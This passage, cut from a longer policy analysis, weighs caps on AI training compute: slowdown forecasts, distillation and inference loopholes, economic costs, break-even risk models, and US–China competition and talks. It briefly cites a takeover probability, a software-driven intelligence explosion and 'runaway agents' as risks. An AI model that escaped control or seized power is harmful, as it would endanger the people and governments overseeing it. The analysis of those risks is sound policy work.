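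Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Under these projections, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because AI would reach that standard later and more of the progress towards it would happen in the slow period. If the levelling off is real, the delays are longer, and even week-long tasks at 50% reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

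The forecast concerns a slowdown in investment, but the same equations give a rough idea of what a legal cap would do. They treat training compute and experiment compute separately, and an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite gives the two almost equal weight. If a cap stopped the growth of training compute while experiment compute kept growing at the old rate, the horizon would grow about half as fast. If neither could grow, the horizon's growth rate would gradually fall toward zero. A limit on total compute would therefore slow progress much more than a limit on the size of a single run.

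All of this excludes a software-driven take-off, an intelligence explosion that needs no extra chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experimental compute limits research, so adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference. When they include human staff in the model, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% rather than 50%. But the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the number of human ones, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model applies only until such a take-off begins.

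The link between compute and capability already appears looser than the forecast assumes. Epoch AI observed in its newsletter that capabilities had risen over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time of AI time horizons since 2024 at 89 days, far shorter than in the trend the forecast starts from. The forecast dates are therefore probably too late, although a shortage of compute could still cause a long delay.

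A July 2026 analysis of the take-off itself uses a modified version of the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's simulation of how AI could automate its own development. It compares a company whose compute is frozen at some point with one whose compute is cut by 90% at that point and then held there. The cut applies equally to experiments, AI research agents and the training of new models.

In this model, a company can't improve its existing AI simply by inventing a better method. It has to spend compute on training with that method. Capability, measured in effective compute, therefore accumulates at this rate:

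gain in effective compute per year = training compute per year × current efficiency

The alternative is the simple formula, which multiplies all the compute a company has ever used by its current efficiency. That works for a new run that starts from scratch under a cap. For a company that keeps improving one model, it would wrongly count training done years earlier as if it had used each new method.

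Immediately after compute is cut to a tenth, progress is ten times slower. It then recovers somewhat, as better methods partly make up for the missing chips. Over the whole take-off, progress is about six times slower in the median result, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Progress that would take a year with fixed compute would therefore take about six years with a tenth of it. The delay would be longer compared with a company whose compute kept growing.

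The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency is growing today, and the estimates of that rate above vary widely. It also depends on how much progress slows when researchers have less compute for experiments, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers. If the cut came two years before AI could replace a company's programmers, the slowdown would be closer to fivefold.

These results strongly support limiting compute, but not any particular cap on training runs. Under MIRI's cap, a company could still use all its compute on smaller runs. To get a sixfold slowdown, a government would have to take away nine-tenths of the chips or restrict how companies divide them.

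### Inference, distillation and stockpiled chips

A cap on training compute doesn't cover inference, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that newer methods improve a model's capabilities by using more compute during inference. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, on difficult science and mathematics questions, early models that reasoned at length before answering did as well as ordinary models trained with about ten times as much compute.

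Reasoning through a problem takes little compute compared with a training run. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, a million tokens of reasoning takes about 7 × 10^16 operations. Reasoning at that length on 13 million problems would take about as much compute as one training run at MIRI's cap. MIRI's study of catch-up progress mentions an experiment in which AI found ways to exploit software flaws for about $24 per success, which almost any criminal could afford.

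Uses of AI that need more compute may be easier to control. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be monitoring those clusters. But the compute needed for inference is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given performance on standard tests has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better methods accounting for a factor of about 3. A limit on inference would lose its effect over time for the same reason that a training cap does.

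Distillation lets developers use less compute for training itself. Epoch AI's newsletter cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a student trained with 10^24 FLOP could come close to a teacher trained with 3 × 10^25. Modern models may not compress as well, but under MIRI's draft, dozens of models that could serve as teachers would remain legal to use.

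Aguirre's proposal to count the teacher's compute too would prevent most of this. Under a worldwide cap, the proposal would matter less than it sounds, because a student usually can't do much better than its teacher. Once students had caught up with the best models from before the cap, no stronger teacher would exist. Combining distillation with longer inference could weaken this limit on students. If an old model reasons for an hour about each problem, its answers may be better than any it can give quickly, and a student could learn to produce those better answers quickly.

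When a cap ended, chips bought during it would add to what Lifland calls a "software overhang" of unused methods. Suppose a cap lasts three years, and each year a company doubles its chips to serve customers and training methods become three times as efficient. When the cap ends, the company can do a training run eight times as large as its largest run before the cap, in the same time and with methods 27 times as efficient. The new run would have 216 times the effective compute of the old one.

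Without the cap, the company might have built the new model sooner. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With efficiency also tripling each year, effective compute would have grown 15-fold a year and passed 216 times its starting level in about two years. In this example, a three-year cap delays the new model by only one year. It also prevents the intermediate models, which people could have tested and learned from.

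The real jump might be smaller, because methods that researchers develop on small runs don't always work on large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company would probably need several large experiments before it could use three years' worth of new methods. Governments could avoid a sudden jump by raising the cap tenfold at a time and testing the resulting models before the next increase.

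### Lowering the cap and limiting research

The simplest response to rising efficiency is to lower the cap. To keep effective compute constant, a regulator would have to divide the cap by g every year. If efficiency triples every year, MIRI's cap would have to fall from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the cap would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half the draft's current threshold for requiring approval.

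Sixteen H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could complete a run of that size in three or four days. The regulator would have to start monitoring smaller clusters. Barnett expects caps to become unworkable eventually if efficiency keeps improving, for instance once somebody can train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

The regulator also wouldn't know g. If it divided the cap by 3 each year and efficiency was really growing sixfold, the largest legal run would have eight times as much effective compute after three years. If efficiency was growing by only 9% a year, the cap would by then be about 20 times stricter than necessary. To reduce this uncertainty, the regulator could test the best models trained just below the cap every few months, and lower the cap when they improved. It would be reacting to progress that had already happened, so it would need to set the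 first cap well below the danger level.

A limit on computing speed, which also restricts experiments and inference, could soften the jump at the end of a cap. *A Narrow Path* proposes a limit of 10^19 FLOP/s. If governments kept that limit in force, the company in the example would need more than six years for its run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming its chips achieved 40% of their top speed. But as methods improve, the same speed limit would allow more effective compute each year, and researchers could still develop many of those methods on small clusters.

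The remaining option is to limit the research itself, as MIRI's draft does. Barnett thinks governments probably need some restriction of this kind to hold back AI for more than a few months. He classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because governments can hardly make people forget a better method once it is public.

MIRI would limit training runs above 10^22 FLOP to methods that existed before the agreement, which inspectors could enforce with a list of approved methods. If that worked, the largest legal runs would stop becoming more efficient, and the cap wouldn't have to fall as quickly. Nobody would check the methods used in runs below 10^22 FLOP.

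Data is harder to restrict than algorithms. If most efficiency gains come from better data, as Epoch AI's newsletter suggests, a list of approved algorithms would leave most of them unrestricted. Developers improve data by filtering out poor text, commissioning examples from experts and having models write practice problems. A publisher or a hospital might do similar work for ordinary reasons, and a ban broad enough to cover all of it would affect many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

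Limits on research would also fail if AI could do the research itself. Barnett points out that tracking human experts would be far less effective once AI systems could do their work. A model may need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run, so governments would also have to monitor inference on small clusters. Anthropic's models already speed up its research, so this problem may arise before a treaty is in place.

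## Economic cost and international competition

Limits on total compute and on research itself are the most likely to hold back AI for long, but they would also be the most expensive. They would impose four kinds of costs: compliance with the rules, investment that a limit makes useless, delayed benefits, and market power for companies already at the limit. These costs overlap. If a ban leaves a data centre idle, its owner loses money because customers lose the services it would have provided, so adding the two losses would count some harm twice.

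Compliance is probably the smallest cost. One public figure comes from The American Conservative, which opposes Amodei's plan and reported that Anthropic's contract with Accenture is worth an average of $200 million a year. Anthropic wants governments to make outside evaluation compulsory, so its spending is a poor guide to what a reluctant company would pay to meet the minimum requirements.

Anthropic's evaluation contract costs about 0.03% as much per year as the four largest data-centre builders forecast in capital spending for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts that spending at $720–740 billion, with $220 billion from Amazon, $195–205 billion from Alphabet, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135–145 billion from Meta. These are the companies' own forecasts, and not all of the money is for AI.

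A limit would strand less of this investment if the equipment had another use. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Hood has an interest in reassuring investors, but if she is right, companies could rent out most of the chips that a training cap freed. A rule that made them leave chips idle would be much more expensive. If everything the four companies bought in 2026 lasted five years, leaving it idle for one year would waste about a fifth of its value, or $146 billion.

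A sudden limit could also hurt lenders. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta $95 billion. If governments announced a limit years ahead, companies could adjust their borrowing, and less investment would be stranded.

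The most useful estimate of the loss from delayed benefits is in a second paper by the economist Li Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). It models a company that spends some months on safety research and then develops its models at the original pace. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late can match its original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it puts the rest into safety, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and the chance of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. In the case with the smallest loss, where safety research is more productive, customers lose 4.1%. Gan is an academic, but the scenario relies on the judgements of AI Futures Project, which favours slowing down.

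The loss is severe at the start, because customers get nothing for the first two years. The total is as low as 13% only because services grow so fast in the model that most of their value comes later. A business that relies on AI today might fail before then.

Market power is the hardest cost to measure. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' lifetime capital spending at more than $2 trillion, and a ban on new data centres would protect whatever part of that serves AI from new competitors. But higher prices mostly move money from customers to companies. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI at prices that just cover its cost, and a ban raises prices by 20% and reduces the amount they buy by 20%. Companies gain $16 billion on what they still sell. Customers lose that $16 billion plus about $2 billion in benefits from the services they no longer buy. Society as a whole loses only the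 $2 billion, but the companies would lose $16 billion a year if the ban ended, which gives them a strong reason to lobby to keep it.

Under the MIRI cap, the largest legal training run would cost about $1 million, so almost any startup could afford one. But companies with models trained above the cap could keep selling them, and nobody could legally train a rival. Models that anyone can download would provide some competition, though they would fall behind if the best existing models were private.

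### The fall in technology shares

On 5 November 2026, two days after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5% and the broader S&P 500 fell 4.4%. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, Newsweek, 2026) reports that these were both indexes' worst days since April 2025. *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (Nam, NPR) puts the loss at more than $2 trillion.

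Investors had reasons to expect stricter rules. Voters had supported restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, and the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had promised an immediate moratorium. But IBTimes UK's *Tech Stocks Just Crashed by $2.3 Trillion Over Fears of Democrats' Promise* (2026) points out that no new restriction had taken effect.

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so the fall is evidence that they thought restrictions had become more likely and would be expensive for the companies. The implied cost depends on how much more likely they thought restrictions had become. If investors thought the chance of a strict limit had risen by 20 percentage points, a $2 trillion fall implies that the limit would cost shareholders $10 trillion, or $4 trillion if they thought it had risen by 50 points.

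By 11 November the market had almost returned to its level before the sell-off, according to Choe (2026), in *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*. Swings of this size also had other causes that autumn. Alphabet lost $500 billion in value in one day in October after disappointing results. On 20 November the Nasdaq fell another 5.28%, which IBTimes Australia's *Nasdaq Rockets 7% in Massive Tech Rebound as Nvidia Soars* attributes to regulation, companies' debts and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The index rose 6.5% on the next trading day, when Nvidia reinstated him, according to RTTNews' *Tech Shares Fuel Rebound In U.S. Stocks* (2026).

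Even a lasting fall in share prices would measure the loss to shareholders, not to society. It would leave out what customers lose when a useful service arrives late. It would also leave out nearly all the benefit of preventing a catastrophe, because investors can't profit from correctly predicting human extinction. Investors were mainly worried about construction, so the fall is weak evidence about a training cap that would still let data centres serve customers.

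### The break-even point for a year's delay

Weighing lost income against a chance of catastrophe requires a value for human life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, uses US estimates of around $10 million per life. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is about $250,000 a year, or roughly six times the average American's consumption. If the same ratio held everywhere, the death of everyone alive would be as bad as losing 6 × 40 = 240 years of world income.

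Suppose a year's delay in AI forgoes benefits worth x% of one year's world income. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than:

x / 240

If the loss recurs every year for the rest of people's lives, it is 40 times as large, and the break-even point rises to x / 6.

| Income forgone | Break-even fall in risk, if the loss lasts one year | Break-even fall in risk, if it recurs every year |
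|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004 percentage points | 0.17 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 8.3 |

The second column applies to a limit that wastes money once. If a rule wasted everything the four companies planned to invest in 2026, about 0.6% of the roughly $120 trillion world economy, it would break even by reducing the chance of catastrophe by one in 40,000. The third column applies to a delay that leaves people permanently poorer than they would have been. If AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 10%, starting that growth a year late would leave income about 7% lower in every later year while the fast growth lasts. To break even, the delay would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 1.2 percentage points, for example from 10% to 8.8%.

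These break-even points are low, so money alone is rarely a good reason to reject a delay that would make AI much safer. It is harder to know whether a delay would do that. If developers wait a year and then build the same system with the same safeguards, the delay postpones the risk without reducing it. A cap that ended in a sudden jump in capability could even increase the risk. Anyone who puts the total chance of catastrophe at 0.5% also could not accept a delay that has to remove 1.2 percentage points of risk to break even.

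Medicine is a better argument for speed than income is. Jones considers an AI that would halve the death rate, from 1% of people a year to 0.5%. A one-year delay would lower the average person's chance of surviving that year by half a percentage point, so to break even it would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about the same amount. That reduction is twelve times the one needed to justify losing 10% of a year's income. The true figure is lower, because most people who die in a given year are old and would gain fewer years from a cure than the average person would lose in a catastrophe.

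### How quickly extra income loses value

The break-even calculation treats an extra dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor, but people who already have a lot gain less from having more. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, the published version of the earlier paper, asks when a society should keep using AI that brings growth at some risk of extinction. In the 2023 version, the society should continue until:

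v = g / δ

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, g is the growth rate with AI, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from more money. Jones's example assumes 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, so the society should stop when v has risen from 6 to 10.

How long that takes depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction adds up to 33%.

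If γ is 2, well-being has a maximum. With today's average US consumption set to c = 1, well-being is 7 − 1/c, so Americans already have 6 out of a possible 7. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. The society should stop then, after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, g / δ is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so the society should not start at all, whichever value of γ is right. Jones stresses that the risk figures are invented.

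A second version of Jones's model assumes that society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and no risk after that. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting if the alternative is a world without AI in which consumption grows 2% a year.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
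| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but a longer life justifies a much larger one. If a takeover is as bad as extinction, the 40% chance of takeover in AI Futures Project's example would be too high in every case with these values of γ. With the same values, the 8% risk in Gan's scenario would be acceptable only if AI also lengthened lives.

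These figures compare adopting AI with never having it. A temporary limit gives up much less, so it can be worthwhile even when the risk is below the figure in the table. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until safety research can't reduce the risk any further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online post, adds pauses to the model. After its author corrected a coding error in August 2025, the post found that a pause was optimal in some cases.

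Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse, because it also ends the human future, should accept less risk than the table shows. But poorer people gain more from extra income, so they may reasonably accept more risk.

Jones returned to the subject in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's US economic output per head. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. One per cent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year,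 so even an expensive limit on AI could be justified if it reduced the risk as effectively as the spending in the model.

### The cheapest kinds of limit

| Limit | Effect on customers now | Effect on customers later | Companies that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap that spares existing models | Very little | No better models from larger runs | Owners of models above the cap |
| Minimum share of compute for customers | More capacity | Slower improvement | Those with the most customers |
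| Ban on building data centres | Capacity stops growing | Shortages and slower improvement | Owners of existing data centres |

AI Futures Project designed its minimum share of chips for customers so that companies could keep earning money. While demand exceeds supply, moving chips from research to customers would even increase revenue at first. The main drawback is that better models would arrive later.

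A building ban costs more for the same slowdown because it restricts every use of computing, including uses that nobody worries about. It would also stop construction that supports the wider economy. Nam describes AI as a big driver of US growth, which ran at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter.

Gan notes that a fixed division of compute determines when new capabilities arrive but leaves their danger uncertain. A ceiling on risk limits the danger, if assessors can measure it, but leaves the arrival dates uncertain. Investors and customers would probably prefer predictable dates, but a safety regulator has more reason to limit the danger.

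A tax on compute would leave a different uncertainty, because the government would set the price of a large run without knowing how many companies would pay it. AI Futures Project mentions taxes as an option but does not develop one, and the deployment tax in the June 2026 essay would apply to models after training. A training tax might have to be very large to deter companies. A run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1 billion at MIRI's price. If the resulting model would earn $20 billion, the tax would have to exceed $19 billion, or 19 times the cost of the compute, to make the run unprofitable. If the government underestimated those earnings, it would collect a lot of money without stopping the run.

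Tradable permits would fix the total amount of compute. Like tradable electricity allowances, they would also need a cap on each run to stop the richest developers from concentrating compute. Auctioning the permits instead of giving them away would also reduce the market-power problem, because the public would receive much of the extra profit from scarcity.

### Competition with China

Every estimate of the benefits of a limit assumes that the limit reduces danger worldwide. If the United States limited its developers and China did not, Chinese companies might build the same dangerous systems a little later. The United States would then have given up its lead, and the military and economic advantages that come with it, for a short delay.

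AI Futures Project replies that much of China's progress depends on US progress. Chinese companies distil US models and use training methods that US researchers discovered, so slower US development would leave them less to copy or steal. The group estimated in August 2026 that the United States was about four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted. The United States could use that time for safety research and speed up again if China came close.

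Based on METR's figure of 89 days for each doubling of AI time horizons, a lead of four to eight months means having models that can complete tasks roughly 2.5 to 6.5 times as long. This advantage is substantial, but careless policy could erase it within a year.

The estimate of a year implies a large effect from copying. For a gap of four to eight months to take 12 months to close, China would have to advance at only a third to two-thirds of the present US speed once it had no new US work to copy. AI Futures Project offers this as a judgement, not a measurement. The time to catch up is:

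time = lead / (Chinese speed − US speed)

Both speeds are fractions of the present US speed. The table's last column uses the sixfold slowdown that the AI Futures Model predicts if companies lose 90% of their compute. It assumes that slower US progress doesn't give China any extra help.

| US lead | Chinese speed | Time to catch up if the US halts | If the US slows sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | One half | 8 months | 12 months |
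| 4 months | Four-fifths | 5 months | 6 months |
| 8 months | One half | 16 months | 24 months |
| 8 months | Four-fifths | 10 months | 13 months |

A year is a reasonable middle estimate, but the time could be six months if Chinese companies need US work less than the group thinks. Slowing down also doesn't undo the copying they have already done, and the safety research that some proposals would make US companies publish could help Chinese developers too.

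The risk that China will steal US models strengthens the case for slowing down. AI Futures Project judges that US companies are far from being able to keep a determined state out of their systems. If China can steal a new model soon after a company trains it, racing gives that company little lasting advantage. A company that slowed down while it improved its security could end up further ahead of China than one that raced.

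Whether a year would be enough depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be 57 times too dangerous for a ceiling of about 1% a month. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times, which takes at least 17.2 months even with all the company's compute. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and a year's lead over China would allow 30. Safety research must then be at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes. The minimum is 72% if the lead allows only six extra months, and 41% if it allows two extra years.

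Nobody knows AI's true productivity. A country acting alone may find that it can't both stay ahead and keep the risk below an acceptable limit. AI Futures Project accepts that a US slowdown could provide at most a year or so of extra time, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades. It thinks US restraint might persuade China to adopt similar rules, since China also has an interest in safe AI, but this is too uncertain to plan on.

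### Talks between governments

After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't let either side inspect the other's data centres or limit what the other trains there.

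Britain has proposed a broader agreement. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to make AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). Burnham wants small working groups to draft principles that each country would carry out itself, as the G20 did after the 2008 financial crisis.

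On 30 November Burnham told MPs he wanted leaders to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four safeguards: people would keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how well companies manage the risks, and the public would share the benefits. Britain's AI Security Institute is expected to propose technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

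The compact would not cap compute, and its safeguards resemble duties already in European and US state law. But the G20 includes both the United States and China, and common standards for outside assessment would make a later cap easier to verify. The promise to share the benefits may also matter, because the G20 includes poorer countries such as India, Indonesia and South Africa. Jones's reasoning suggests that poorer countries would accept more risk in return for growth, and they would have less reason to support a limit if only rich countries already had good AI.

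The timetable is slow, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Burnham conceded the world could not wait for the summit. If AI time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete, keep doubling every 89 days, they will double four more times before the leaders meet, to about 16 times their current length.
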